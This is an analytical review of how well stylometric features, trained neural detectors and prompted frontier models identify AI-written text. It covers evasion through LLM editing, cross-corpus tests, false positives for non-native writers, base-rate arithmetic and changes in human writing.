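That 34% is for a classifier trained on edited text. Shan and colleagues also tested their original classifier, trained only on fully generated text, on the edited texts. It flagged 8.5% of texts with an edit ratio of up to 20%, 32.4% of those between 60% and 80%, and about 28% overall. It also wrongly flagged about 7% of unedited texts, so a light edit hardly raised the chance of being flagged.

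Retraining may not solve the problem. The new classifier caught 87% of the edited texts at its best threshold, but its accuracy on a balanced test set was only 72.5%. If it caught a similar share of the edited texts there, it must have flagged about 42% of the human ones.

The comparison favors EditLens because the editing prompts came from EditLens's own test data and the logistic regression learned from edits of only 20 documents. Edited texts also contained "notably" 27 times as often as human texts and "consequently" 21 times as often, but none of the 14 features counts individual words. A larger set of stylometric features might therefore do better.

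### What editing changes

Shan and colleagues report that editing sharply lowers lexical density, the share of words that carry content (*d* = −3.10), and barely changes lexical diversity (+0.24) or entropy (−0.28). But in their appendix, where they split the edits into eight types, lexical density rose in seven and was almost unchanged for grammar correction (−0.01). The −3.10 is probably a mistake, because the overall average can't fall sharply if density didn't fall noticeably for any type of edit.

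The small change in entropy also combines two opposite effects, since entropy fell when the model shortened a text (−0.61) and rose when it added detail (+0.47).

In *Voice Under Revision*, Van Nuenen (2026) found larger changes with newer models. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro revised 300 personal stories, which averaged 244 words. Each of the 13 measured features moved in the same direction under all three models. When the prompt asked for an improved version, the share of function words fell by 8%, contractions by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%. A measure of lexical diversity that depends little on text length rose by 53%, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. A lower share of function words means a higher share of content words, which agrees with the GEN study's appendix but not its headline figure.

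Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average effect by 32% but mostly left its direction unchanged. Revision also made the stories harder to trace to their originals. When van Nuenen matched each improved story to the nearest of the 300 originals, the match was correct for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's versions, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's.

Van Nuenen's effect sizes suggest that a detector could work, although the study did not test one. The share of a story covered by its own 50 most frequent words fell by 1.76 standard deviations after revision. If both sets of values followed bell curves of equal width, that feature alone would separate originals from revisions with an AUROC of about 0.89. Shan and colleagues got a lower AUROC, 0.80, from 14 features, but their corpus mixes five genres and includes many lighter edits.

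Editing by an LLM can reduce lexical diversity. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve 3,000 passages from research papers, and the edited versions had longer words but lower lexical diversity. A detector that treats high diversity as a sign of editing would mistake the originals for the edited versions.

### Which claims of evasion hold up?

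The best-supported claim is that a classifier using a small set of counted features usually misses human text edited by an LLM if it was trained on fully generated text but not on edited text. Whether light edits count as evasion is debatable, since most of the words are still the person's own. Heavy rewriting is a more serious problem for the 14 features in GEN, because retraining on edited text improved detection but caused many false alarms.

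The evidence is much weaker that prompting a model can make it write like a given person and so escape detection. In passages of about 500 to 700 words, classifiers trained on imitations still recognized most of them, whether the classifiers used grammatical features or word counts. The imitations that escaped detection were mostly tested with general-purpose tools, such as a style embedding or GPTZero, that had not been retrained on such text. Gemini 3 Pro is a partial exception, but the random forest may have classified its text as human because so much of it was copied from human writing.

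The evidence on fine-tuning shows only that a small model can match an author's common-word frequencies closely enough to defeat Burrows's Delta, even on 6,000-token samples. Salnikov and Bonch-Osmolovskaya did not train a stylometric classifier on the fine-tuned models' text, so we don't know whether doing so would restore detection, or how well such a classifier would work on a single diary entry.

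## Do learned detectors and frontier models transfer better?

Detectors that learn their own features also lose accuracy on new corpora. When El Attar and colleagues tested Longformer and the SVM on new texts, Longformer's macro F1 fell further. Xia and colleagues' neural detectors were sometimes only 57% accurate on a new genre. Tufts, Zhao and Li, in *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models*, tested seven detectors on unfamiliar domains, datasets and models, and they performed poorly. Some had learned from labelled texts, and others relied on word predictability.

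Two other approaches depend less on a single labelled corpus. One starts from a representation of style that a neural network learned from human writing. The other asks a frontier model, one of the most capable LLMs available, to identify who wrote the text.

### Learned representations of style

Style embeddings such as LUAR learn from texts labelled by author. An author's favorite topics can then pass for style.

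Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, trained a representation called LUSR without author labels. They had Mistral 7B paraphrase about a million Reddit posts, then trained a second model to restore the original wording from the paraphrase and two vectors computed from the original post. One vector came from a fixed network that represents meaning, and the other came from LUSR. Since the paraphrase and the fixed network already supplied the meaning, LUSR could help mainly by encoding what the paraphrase had changed, such as punctuation and syntax.

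To find a particular LLM's texts, the researchers average the LUSR vectors of a few known examples and measure how similar a new text is to that average. They tested this on M4, with nine LLMs and five domains that were absent from LUSR's training. The table gives AUROC for thresholds that flag at most 1% of human texts, multiplied by 100 so that guessing scores 50.

| Detector | Labelled texts it uses | MAGE | M4 |
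|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer | MAGE training texts | 81 | 58 |
| LUSR, outlier version | MAGE training texts | 78 | Not reported |
| LUSR, one example | One M4 text by the target LLM | Not reported | 69 |
| LUSR, five examples | Five M4 texts by the target LLM | Not reported | 96 |
| Binoculars | None | 54 | 69 |

LUSR's score of 96 is excellent, but it relies on five examples from the same LLM and domain as the texts it has to detect. A teacher who doesn't know which model a student may have used can't supply those examples. With one example, LUSR only matches Binoculars, which doesn't need any.

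The outlier version doesn't need examples from the target LLM. It learns where MAGE's machine texts cluster and labels anything far from that cluster as human. Its full AUROC was 0.97 on unseen models, compared with 0.93 for Longformer, but 0.91 on unseen domains, compared with 0.95. The original MAGE study reports 0.93 for Longformer on unseen domains, so the two Longformer figures may be swapped. That would narrow both gaps without changing which detector did better. Rivera Soto and colleagues do not report the outlier version's score on M4, which would have been the most direct cross-corpus comparison with Longformer.

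*StyleDecipher* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2025) combines counts with learned features. GPT-3.5 rewrites a text, and the detector compares the two versions by their shared n-grams, the number of edits needed to turn one into the other, and the similarity of their embeddings. This builds on an earlier finding that LLMs change human text more than their own. The researchers trained an XGBoost classifier on one of five collections (Reuters news, student essays, Yelp reviews, research abstracts and computer code) and tested it on the other four. StyleDecipher had a higher average F1 than the other detectors, with an advantage of up to 36.3%.

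This test was easier than most of the cross-corpus tests of counted features. The machine texts in all five collections came from ChatGPT or GPT-3.5, so the generator hardly changed. The researchers also computed F1 at whichever threshold gave the best result, which hides the threshold errors that caused much of the SVM's loss.

### Asking a frontier model

A prompted model needs no labelled examples. It answers a question about the text using what it learned in general training. It has not been trained on any corpus for this particular task, although its pretraining data may include a public benchmark.

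Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, ran the largest test of this approach. They combined 24 public datasets, including essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and web pages, and separated a text's ideas (its claims, events and organization) from its prose (the wording). After exclusions, the corpus held 36,427 documents:

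| Ideas | Prose | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 11,689 |
| AI | AI | 16,149 |
| Human | AI | 8,539 |
| AI | Human | 50 |

In the smallest group, people retold an LLM's stories in their own words. The third group includes human texts that an LLM rewrote or polished.

The researchers prompted each model to list its observations with quotations, weigh them, and estimate what share of the ideas and of the prose came from AI. A share of at least 0.5 counted as AI. They ran 72 models from 13 labs on a sample of 860 documents, and ten of those models on the full corpus. They also tested three detectors trained for the task: Pangram 4.1 and ProseLens for prose, and IdeaLens for ideas.

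The next table gives accuracy on the full corpus. The first four columns of figures are for prose, and the last shows the average accuracy on ideas across the four groups.

| System | Fully human | AI ideas, human prose | Fully AI | Human ideas, AI prose | Ideas, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.0% | 96.0% | 98.9% | 83.3% | 90.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 100% | 98.6% | 82.4% | 88.7% |
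| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.7% | 100% | 97.3% | 81.3% | 88.6% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.8% | 70.0% | 93.4% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 99.9% | 96.0% | 96.7% | Not scored | – |
| ProseLens | 99.9% | 100% | 93.9% | 45.7% | – |
| IdeaLens | – | – | – | – | 87.1% |

The three leading models are as good as Pangram on the groups where all of them have scores. Their lead over IdeaLens on ideas is less certain, because the group of 50 documents counts for a quarter of the average. In that group, Sol was right on 72% of the documents and IdeaLens on 68%, a difference of two documents.

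Texts with human ideas and AI prose were the hardest group for prose detection, partly because of how they were labeled. Desai and colleagues count a text as AI prose after any LLM edit, but the lightest edits in one dataset changed a median of 2% of the words, so a model that classifies such a text as human is arguably right.

Claude Fable 5.2 was too expensive to run on everything. On the 860 documents, it averaged 94.4% for prose and 96.6% for ideas.

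### False positives and capability

The researchers measured false-positive rates on 9,687 English human texts, and recall on all texts with AI prose, including edited ones.

| System | False-positive rate | Recall | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.10% | 93.0% | 96.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.10% | 93.5% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 0.01% | 91.8% | 94.6% |
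| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 2.15% | 82.7% | 62.0% |
| Pangram 4.1 | 0.00% | 96.7% (fully AI texts only) | – |
| ProseLens | 0.03% | 77.2% | – |

Carbon flagged one human text and Pangram flagged none, though Pangram's false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.03%. These counts leave out 2,002 human documents that were not in English or might contain machine translation. Carbon's 99.7% accuracy on all the human documents implies about 35 errors, so nearly all of them were in the excluded group. Some of these may be correct detections of machine translation.

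Counted features probably do much worse at such low false-positive rates. Shan and colleagues' 14 features had an AUROC of 0.97 for human against fully generated text in GEN. If both classes' scores followed bell curves of equal width, recall would be about 63% at a 1% false-positive rate. This is a rough estimate from different texts, but the gap from the frontier models is wide, even though their figures include edited texts, which are harder to detect.

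Detection has improved along with general capability. GPT-4o, released in 2024, labelled both ideas and prose correctly 27% of the time, averaged over the four groups. GPT-5.2 managed 59% and Fable 5.2 91%. Across 61 models, this accuracy correlated at 0.94 with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The correlation doesn't show that better reasoning is the cause, because newer models have also trained on a web with more machine text, which Desai and colleagues suggest probably helps them recognize it.

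To check whether the models had memorized the benchmarks, the researchers tested Opus 5.5 and Sol on 200 stories from after both models' training cutoffs. Their accuracy on prose was 0.5 and 1.6 points lower, respectively, than on the main corpus's fiction, so memorization is unlikely to explain their results. But Opus and Sol had written all the machine stories, so the test did not cover unfamiliar generators. A separate task, identifying which lab's model wrote a text, provides better evidence about those. Opus 5.5 was nearly always right about texts by Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, both released after it.

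A second check used 1,000 news articles published in November 2026. Fable 5.2 matched Pangram's labels on 97.6% of them. Opus 5.5 and Carbon matched on 93% and 95.5%, but flagged only 77% and 78% of the articles that Pangram labelled as AI. Nobody knows who wrote these articles, so either label could be wrong where they disagree.

### How far can we trust Pangram's results?

Pangram is a neural network trained on labelled human and machine texts. Emi and Spero (2024) describe how they built the first version in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*. They searched for human texts that the network wrongly flagged, had an LLM write a counterpart to each one, and trained the network again with these pairs. The pairs resemble a parallel corpus concentrated on the detector's mistakes, and training on them targets false positives in unfamiliar kinds of human writing.

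Desai and colleagues did not score Pangram 4.1 on the group of texts with human ideas in AI prose, because Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only after the editing passes a threshold. Its 97.6% average covers only the other three groups, so it is not comparable with the frontier models' four-group averages of 94% to 95%. On the same three groups, those models score 98% to 99%. One of the study's authors works for Pangram Labs, which also donated credits, but the finding that general-purpose models match Pangram does little to favor the company.

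Learned detectors can perform very differently on the same new corpus. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) compared two on ordinary web pages. Pangram 4 flagged two of 20,100 pages from an early control period, while an openly available detector flagged 1,593. On machine texts in languages other than English, Pangram caught 70.8% and the open detector 36.3%. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram 4.1's documentation excludes AI translations and reference sections from its intended use and warns about errors from extracting text from PDFs.

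### What counted features still offer

An ordinary computer can count features cheaply, without sending a student's essay to an outside company. Desai and colleagues calculate that, at standard prices, checking 1,000 documents averaging 751 words costs $27 with Sol and $376 with Pangram 4.1. An organization could run an open-weight model itself, but these models are less accurate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for example, flagged 20.6% of the news articles that Pangram labelled as human.

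Anyone with a linear classifier's code can also check exactly how much each feature moved the score. Rerunning the classifier gives the same result, whereas rerunning the same prompt changed up to four of 190 prose verdicts for Opus 5.5.

Frontier models give reasons in plain language, with quotations that a reader can look up. Pairs of models mostly cited the same evidence about a text's prose but agreed less about which piece was decisive. Readers cannot as easily check whether the stated reasons produced the verdict. In a test of four prompts on about 5,500 documents, replacing a bare question with the full prompt, which required reasons, raised Sol's accuracy on prose only from 88.3% to 89.8%, so Sol apparently did not need to write out its reasons to judge the prose.

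An observation can also be correct and still be poor evidence. *Show, Don't TELL* (2026) presents TELL, a detector that highlights suspicious words and explains them. In one example, it correctly identified a Cyrillic letter in an English sentence and called it a sign of AI output. Someone trying to evade detection could have inserted the letter whether a human or a model wrote the sentence. Counted features have the same weakness. Even an accurate count of nominalizations is weak evidence in a subject where everyone uses them.

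These advantages don't make up for the difference in accuracy when the aim is to decide who wrote a text and a good detector or frontier model is available. They matter more when texts must stay private, when there are millions of them, or when the aim is to describe how two collections differ.

### Has anyone compared them on the same unseen corpus?

No study appears to have tested counted features, a trained neural detector and a current frontier model on the same corpus, one new to all three. El Attar and colleagues compared counted features with a trained neural detector on the same new texts. Desai and colleagues compared a trained neural detector with a current frontier model but did not test counted features. Their corpus includes 1,835 documents from GEN.

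The Prompt Index's *AI Text Detectors Put to the Test* describes a benchmark of a wider range of methods, including stylometric hybrids, neural networks and prompted LLMs. One of its two corpora is HC3, which has 23,363 pairs of human and ChatGPT texts. Results on its early ChatGPT text are a weak guide to how the methods would rank on text from late-2026 models.

The missing comparison would be fairly easy to run because the 24 datasets are public. Researchers could train a classifier on the Biber features of 23 of them, test it on the remaining one, and compare its errors with those of Pangram and the frontier models on the same documents.

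## What does a cross-corpus test establish?

If a classifier works on a second corpus, it doesn't depend on quirks found only in the first, but it may still depend on quirks that both corpora share. For example, a detector might learn to treat curly quotation marks as a sign of human writing because the human half of its training corpus comes from published books. If the second corpus also takes its human texts from books, the detector will do well there whether it relies on quotation marks or on grammar. To find out which, we would need a corpus with the same quotation marks in both halves.

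Bayes' rule makes this exact. For two explanations of a detector's accuracy, a quirk of the corpus and a real difference in style, a successful test changes the odds as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{quirk}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{style}\mid\text{success})} = \frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{quirk})}{P(\text{success}\mid\text{style})}\times\frac{P(\text{quirk})}{P(\text{style})}$$

If both corpora share the quirk, the detector is about equally likely to succeed under either explanation. The first fraction on the right is then close to 1, so we learn almost nothing from the test.

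When a detector fails a cross-corpus test, the result shows that something relevant changed between the corpora but doesn't identify what it was. Reinhart and colleagues' random forests did badly on M4's abstracts, but the genre, generator, prompt and length had all changed, so any of these could be responsible. The features may even still separate the new texts well, and the detector may have failed only because its threshold was wrong for them.

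### Hidden links between corpora

Researchers often build a second corpus the way they built the first, with the same prompt, models, length limit and cleaning script. Each shared step can introduce the same artifact into both. In HAP-E and CAP, for example, the human chunk stops after about 500 words, while a model asked for 500 words may end with a conclusion. A classifier that learned to recognize conclusions would transfer from one corpus to the other. This difference probably affects Biber features only slightly, but a test between these two corpora could not reveal the effect.

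Cleaning can also create differences. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, studied 44 years of papers from CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction. They initially found that recent papers shared fewer four-word phrases than earlier ones. The cause was the publisher's permission notice, which their program had left in 20 of 25 sampled papers from 2020 but only 6% of those from 2019.

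In many corpora, the human texts are also older than most of the machine texts, because researchers often choose writing from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to be sure that people wrote it. A classifier may then learn partly to separate older writing from recent writing, and testing it on a second corpus with the same age difference will not reveal this.

*Same Origin, Different Verdicts* measured how well a text's source alone predicts whether a human or a machine wrote it. In a corpus of 1,882 Russian documents, a baseline that used only where each document came from reached a median AUROC of 1.0. A detector can therefore score highly on such a corpus without using any information about style. Formatting can also affect the result. In one case, a step meant to remove emphasis markers changed a confident "machine" verdict to "human" because it altered which lines the program treated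 as headings, even though every character of the text stayed the same.

### Changing one factor at a time

The main comparison in the Russian study avoids these problems by comparing texts by the same model. Four models wrote texts for the same 45 tasks, and the two texts in each pair differed only in how the prompt worded the task. For example, some prompts were neutral, and others told the model to avoid typical features of machine text. The study scored the texts with a hand-weighted index of features, a classifier trained on the same features, a measure based on a language model's predictions, and an LLM judge. The change in wording lowered the first three scores and raised the judge's. All four effects were statistically significant, although a machine had written every text.

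We can test a stylometric detector the same way. Suppose we train a classifier on news articles and GPT-4o's continuations of them, then freeze its weights and threshold. Each test below changes one condition.

| Test | What changes | Error rate that can change |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing except the sample: new articles from the same newspapers, with new continuations | Neither, apart from chance |
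| Human source | Human articles from other newspapers; the machine texts stay the same | False positives |
| Generator | Another model continues the same articles | Misses |
| Prompt | GPT-4o gets a headline instead of an opening | Misses |
| Cleaning | A different script processes the same texts | Both |
| Length | The same texts, cut to 200 words | Both |
| Genre | Short stories and continuations of them | Both |

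Results are easier to interpret when the two error rates are reported separately. If only the generator changes, a frozen classifier's false-positive rate stays the same because the human texts are the same. The samples also have to be large enough, since a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 6 points with 100 texts and still nearly 3 with 500.

These tests would miss losses that arise only when two conditions change together. A new genre and a new model might each lower a detector's score by 5 points alone but by 25 in combination, so a second round should change conditions in pairs, as El Attar and colleagues did with domains and model families. Genre is the hardest condition to isolate because stories also differ from news in topic and in who writes them.

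### What a successful test leaves open

A detector could pass all of these tests and still fail on text from the next model. In *Different Time, Different Language*, Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) trained a simple word-frequency classifier on Czech texts by people and GPT-4o. It missed about 1% of the texts by GPT-4o Mini and 27% of those by Llama 3.1 405B, neither of which was in its training data. A test on GPT-4o Mini alone would have suggested that the classifier worked on new models.

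Most corpora contain only single-author texts, so mixed authorship is a separate problem. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a study of 1,445 texts co-written by people and a model. In almost half of them, the average stretch by one author was three sentences or less. Feature rates from so few words are too noisy to show who wrote them.

A detector that works in English will not necessarily work in another language either. Milička and colleagues compared English with Czech and found that the gap between model and human writing differed in size.

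Transfer also does not explain why a feature differs. If participial clauses indicate LLM writing in ten corpora, the cause could be instruction tuning, the pretraining texts or a style of prompt that all ten corpora share. The cause affects how long the detector will keep working. If it is instruction tuning, the difference could disappear when a developer changes the tuning in a new release.

### False positives for second-language writers

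A low average false-positive rate can hide a high rate for one group of writers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by Chinese students and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. According to Al Ali and colleagues, the detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays and 5.1% of the Americans'. Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to predictable wording, because writers with a limited vocabulary tend to choose words that a language model rates as likely.

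*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study, also reports a test in which ChatGPT changed the essays' vocabulary. False positives fell sharply when it gave the Chinese students' essays more native-sounding words, and rose when it simplified the words in the American essays. Vocabulary was therefore probably part of the cause, but the two groups also differed in age and assignment.

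Al Ali and colleagues repeated the comparison in Czech with three detectors: their word-frequency classifier, a neural network called RobeCzech, and the commercial product Plagramme. The table shows the share of human texts that each detector wrongly flagged.

| Human texts | Word frequencies | RobeCzech | Plagramme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by non-native students | 8.7% | 32.6% | 2.0% |
| Essays by native schoolchildren | 6.2% | 37.7% | 1.0% |
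| Essays by advanced non-native writers | 24.1% | 75.9% | 0.0% |
| Essays by native writers aged 16 to 18 | 24.1% | 66.2% | 3.5% |
| Thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT | 80.2% | 35.0% | 4.0% |

They conclude that none of the detectors was systematically biased against non-native writers. That is a fair summary, but the samples are too small to rule out some bias. The word-frequency classifier's rates of 8.7% and 6.2% come from 450 essays each, so the true gap could be up to about 6 points. The two advanced groups have only 29 essays each, so even a 20-point gap could have gone unnoticed. Genre affected this classifier far more than native language did, and it flagged four out of five thesis abstracts.

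Formatting made an earlier version of RobeCzech look biased against non-native writers. It flagged 47.6% of their essays and 28.4% of the schoolchildren's, but the schoolchildren's files contained non-breaking spaces, which keep two words on one line. When the researchers replaced these with ordinary spaces, the rate for the schoolchildren rose to 57.6%.

Al Ali and colleagues think Czech differs from English because its grammar gives learners more chances to make mistakes. Mistakes make a text less predictable, which offsets the effect of a small vocabulary. On Liang and colleagues' English essays, Plagramme still flagged 23.1% of those by Chinese students and none of those by Americans. This is well below the 48% that the best detector flagged in 2023, but the gap between the two groups is still large.

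A much larger English study had more mixed results. Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues (2025, *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection*) ran 16 detectors on 41,743 essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, about a quarter of whom were still learning English. After controlling for text length and predictability, they looked for effects of gender, race, English-learner status and family income that were both statistically significant and large enough to matter. They found 12 such effects among 64 combinations of detector and attribute. Four of these concerned English-learner status, and in all four the detector was more likely to flag the learners' essays.

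Two of those four detectors did no better than chance at telling these student essays from machine ones. Zippy, which measures how well a text compresses, had an AUROC of 0.26, and a version of DeTeCtive had 0.48. The most accurate detector, Desklib, had an AUROC of 0.99, and its average scores for learners and other students differed by only 0.001. This suggests that a detector can be accurate without penalizing learners, at least on essays from a familiar source.

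Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, kept author and content fixed by comparing each of 135,389 academic manuscripts by non-native writers with the version that a native-speaking editor had corrected. The manuscripts came from an editing company where one of the three researchers works. The table shows false-positive rates for four of their 13 detectors on manuscripts from before ChatGPT.

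| Detector | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank (word predictability) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE's neural detector | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

Editing made some detectors more likely to flag a manuscript and others less likely. The exact size of the change is uncertain, because the paper also gives a drop of 13 points for MAGE's detector over the same period. Park and colleagues' results show that detectors respond to polished English. The results do not measure bias between groups, because the study had no native authors for comparison. The average changes in style were small. Sentences shortened by less than one word, and the type-token ratio rose from 0.407 to 0.412.

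Other groups have received less attention. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran OpenAI's 2019 detector on about 60,000 Reddit posts. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of those from general forums. When they cut all posts to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is small and could come from what people discuss in those forums. *BAID* (2025) collects texts for similar tests on dialect, age and disability.

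None of these studies tested a classifier based on Biber features, and it is hard to guess whether such a classifier would misclassify first- or second-language writers more often. Detectors that measure predictability penalize a limited vocabulary, whereas a classifier trained on GEN would treat high lexical diversity as a sign of machine writing. Kendro and colleagues found no significant difference in lexical diversity between first- and second-language writers, so this feature may affect both groups about equally, though grammatical features could still favor either one.

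### How often is a flag right?

On held-out HAP-E texts, Reinhart and colleagues' seven-way forest caught 95.8% of the LLM texts and wrongly flagged 9.8% of the human ones. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy would be 93%. A teacher who sees a flag needs to know instead how likely the flagged text is to be machine-written, which also depends on the share of machine-written texts among those checked.

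Suppose 100 of 1,000 essays are machine-written. The detector correctly flags 95.8 of them on average. It also flags 9.8% of the 900 human essays, or 88.2. Only 95.8 of the 184 flags are right, about 52%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of the texts is machine-written, and the detector has a detection rate $d$ and a false-positive rate $f$, then

$$P(\text{machine}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

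The last column of the table shows what happens if the false-positive rate is 1% and the detection rate stays the same.

| Machine texts per 1,000 | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Flags that are right | Flags that are right, 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 479.0 | 49.0 | 91% | 99% |
| 100 | 95.8 | 88.2 | 52% | 91% |
| 20 | 19.2 | 96.0 | 17% | 66% |

Pudasaini and colleagues cite Turnitin's claim that its widely used detector wrongly flags fewer than 1% of human documents. Their own SVM wrongly flagged 6.0% of the human texts in PAN, so if one essay in ten were machine-written, only 64% of the essays it flagged would be machine-written.

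A new corpus can make this much worse. El Attar and colleagues' classifiers flagged an estimated 35% of human texts when both the domain and the model family were new. At that rate, if one essay in ten were machine-written, fewer than a quarter of the flagged essays would be machine-written.

Running a second detector helps less than it seems to, because detectors tend to make mistakes on the same texts. If the seven detectors Liang and colleagues tested had erred independently, all seven would have flagged at most about 3% of the Chinese students' essays. They unanimously flagged 19.8%.

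### Human writing is changing too

None of these calculations account for how people's writing has changed since LLMs became common. Colando and colleagues trained their 99.5%-accurate classifier on expert articles, LLM texts and student reports from 2021 and 2022, then applied it to student reports from 2024 and 2025. Few of the later reports looked entirely like LLM writing, but most were closer than the earlier ones to both the LLM texts and the expert articles. For the final fifth of a report, the classifier's average probability that the text belonged with the earlier student reports fell from 75.2% to 61.0%.

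The largest changes were in features that LLMs overuse. Present participles rose by 0.93 standard deviations, average word length by 0.89 and nominalizations by 0.41. The verb "underscore" never appeared in the earlier reports but appeared 35 times in the later ones. Colando and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that students were consulting LLMs. They cite a 2024 survey of more than 95,000 American students in which two-thirds reported using generative AI. Students may also have picked up the style from what they read. The reports also come from a single course.

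Kosch and colleagues found similar changes in 14,262 CHI papers from 1982 to 2026. Between 2021–2023 and 2024–2026, nominalizations rose from 541 to 628 per 10,000 words, and a measure of lexical diversity that depends little on text length rose by 19%. A logistic regression using only function words distinguished papers from the two periods with an AUROC of 0.864. The same test on papers from 2011 to 2016, split at 2014, gave an AUROC of only 0.581, so the method does not always find a large difference between periods.

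LLMs can't have started this change. Kosch and colleagues date the break in word length to 2021 or 2022, and authors submitted the 2021 papers in September 2020. But most of the increase came after 2023. The typical paper's average word length was 5.3 letters in 2020, 5.4 in 2023 and 5.8 in 2026. The researchers conclude that LLMs accelerated an existing trend, which is plausible, but CHI also dropped its page limits in 2021 and gained many new authors.

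A word's frequency can rise and fall within a few years. "Delve" rose from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024, then fell to 0.06 in 2026. A detector built on the words that were popular in 2024 would already be out of date.

There is also experimental evidence that LLMs reduce the differences between people's writing. The Nature Asia press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes Zhivar Sourati and colleagues' study of more than 880,000 texts, including news, essays and social media posts. When GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrote thousands of human texts, variation in the complexity of the writing fell by 21% to 50%, although the meaning mostly stayed the same. Kosch and colleagues say their results contradict the claim that LLMs make writing more uniform. But their clearest evidence is that vocabulary became more varied within each paper, which can happen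 even as papers become more like one another.

These changes cause an old classifier to flag more people. Students' use of participles, for example, rose by 0.93 standard deviations. If the rates follow a bell curve with an unchanged spread, a cut-off that 5% of the earlier reports exceeded would now flag 24% of reports. Some of those flags would be correct because an LLM wrote part of the report, but other flagged students would only have absorbed the style or asked an LLM to correct their grammar.

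Moving the threshold only partly solves this, because human writing has moved closer to machine writing. Suppose scores average 0 for human texts and 2 for machine texts, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the human average rises to 0.5, accuracy at the best threshold falls from 84% to 77%.

Resetting the threshold also requires recent texts that people are known to have written without an LLM's help. Texts from before ChatGPT were once a safe choice, but they no longer represent how people write. Researchers could instead have people write under supervision, but an essay written in an exam hall differs in length, polish and purpose from one a student wrote at home over a week.
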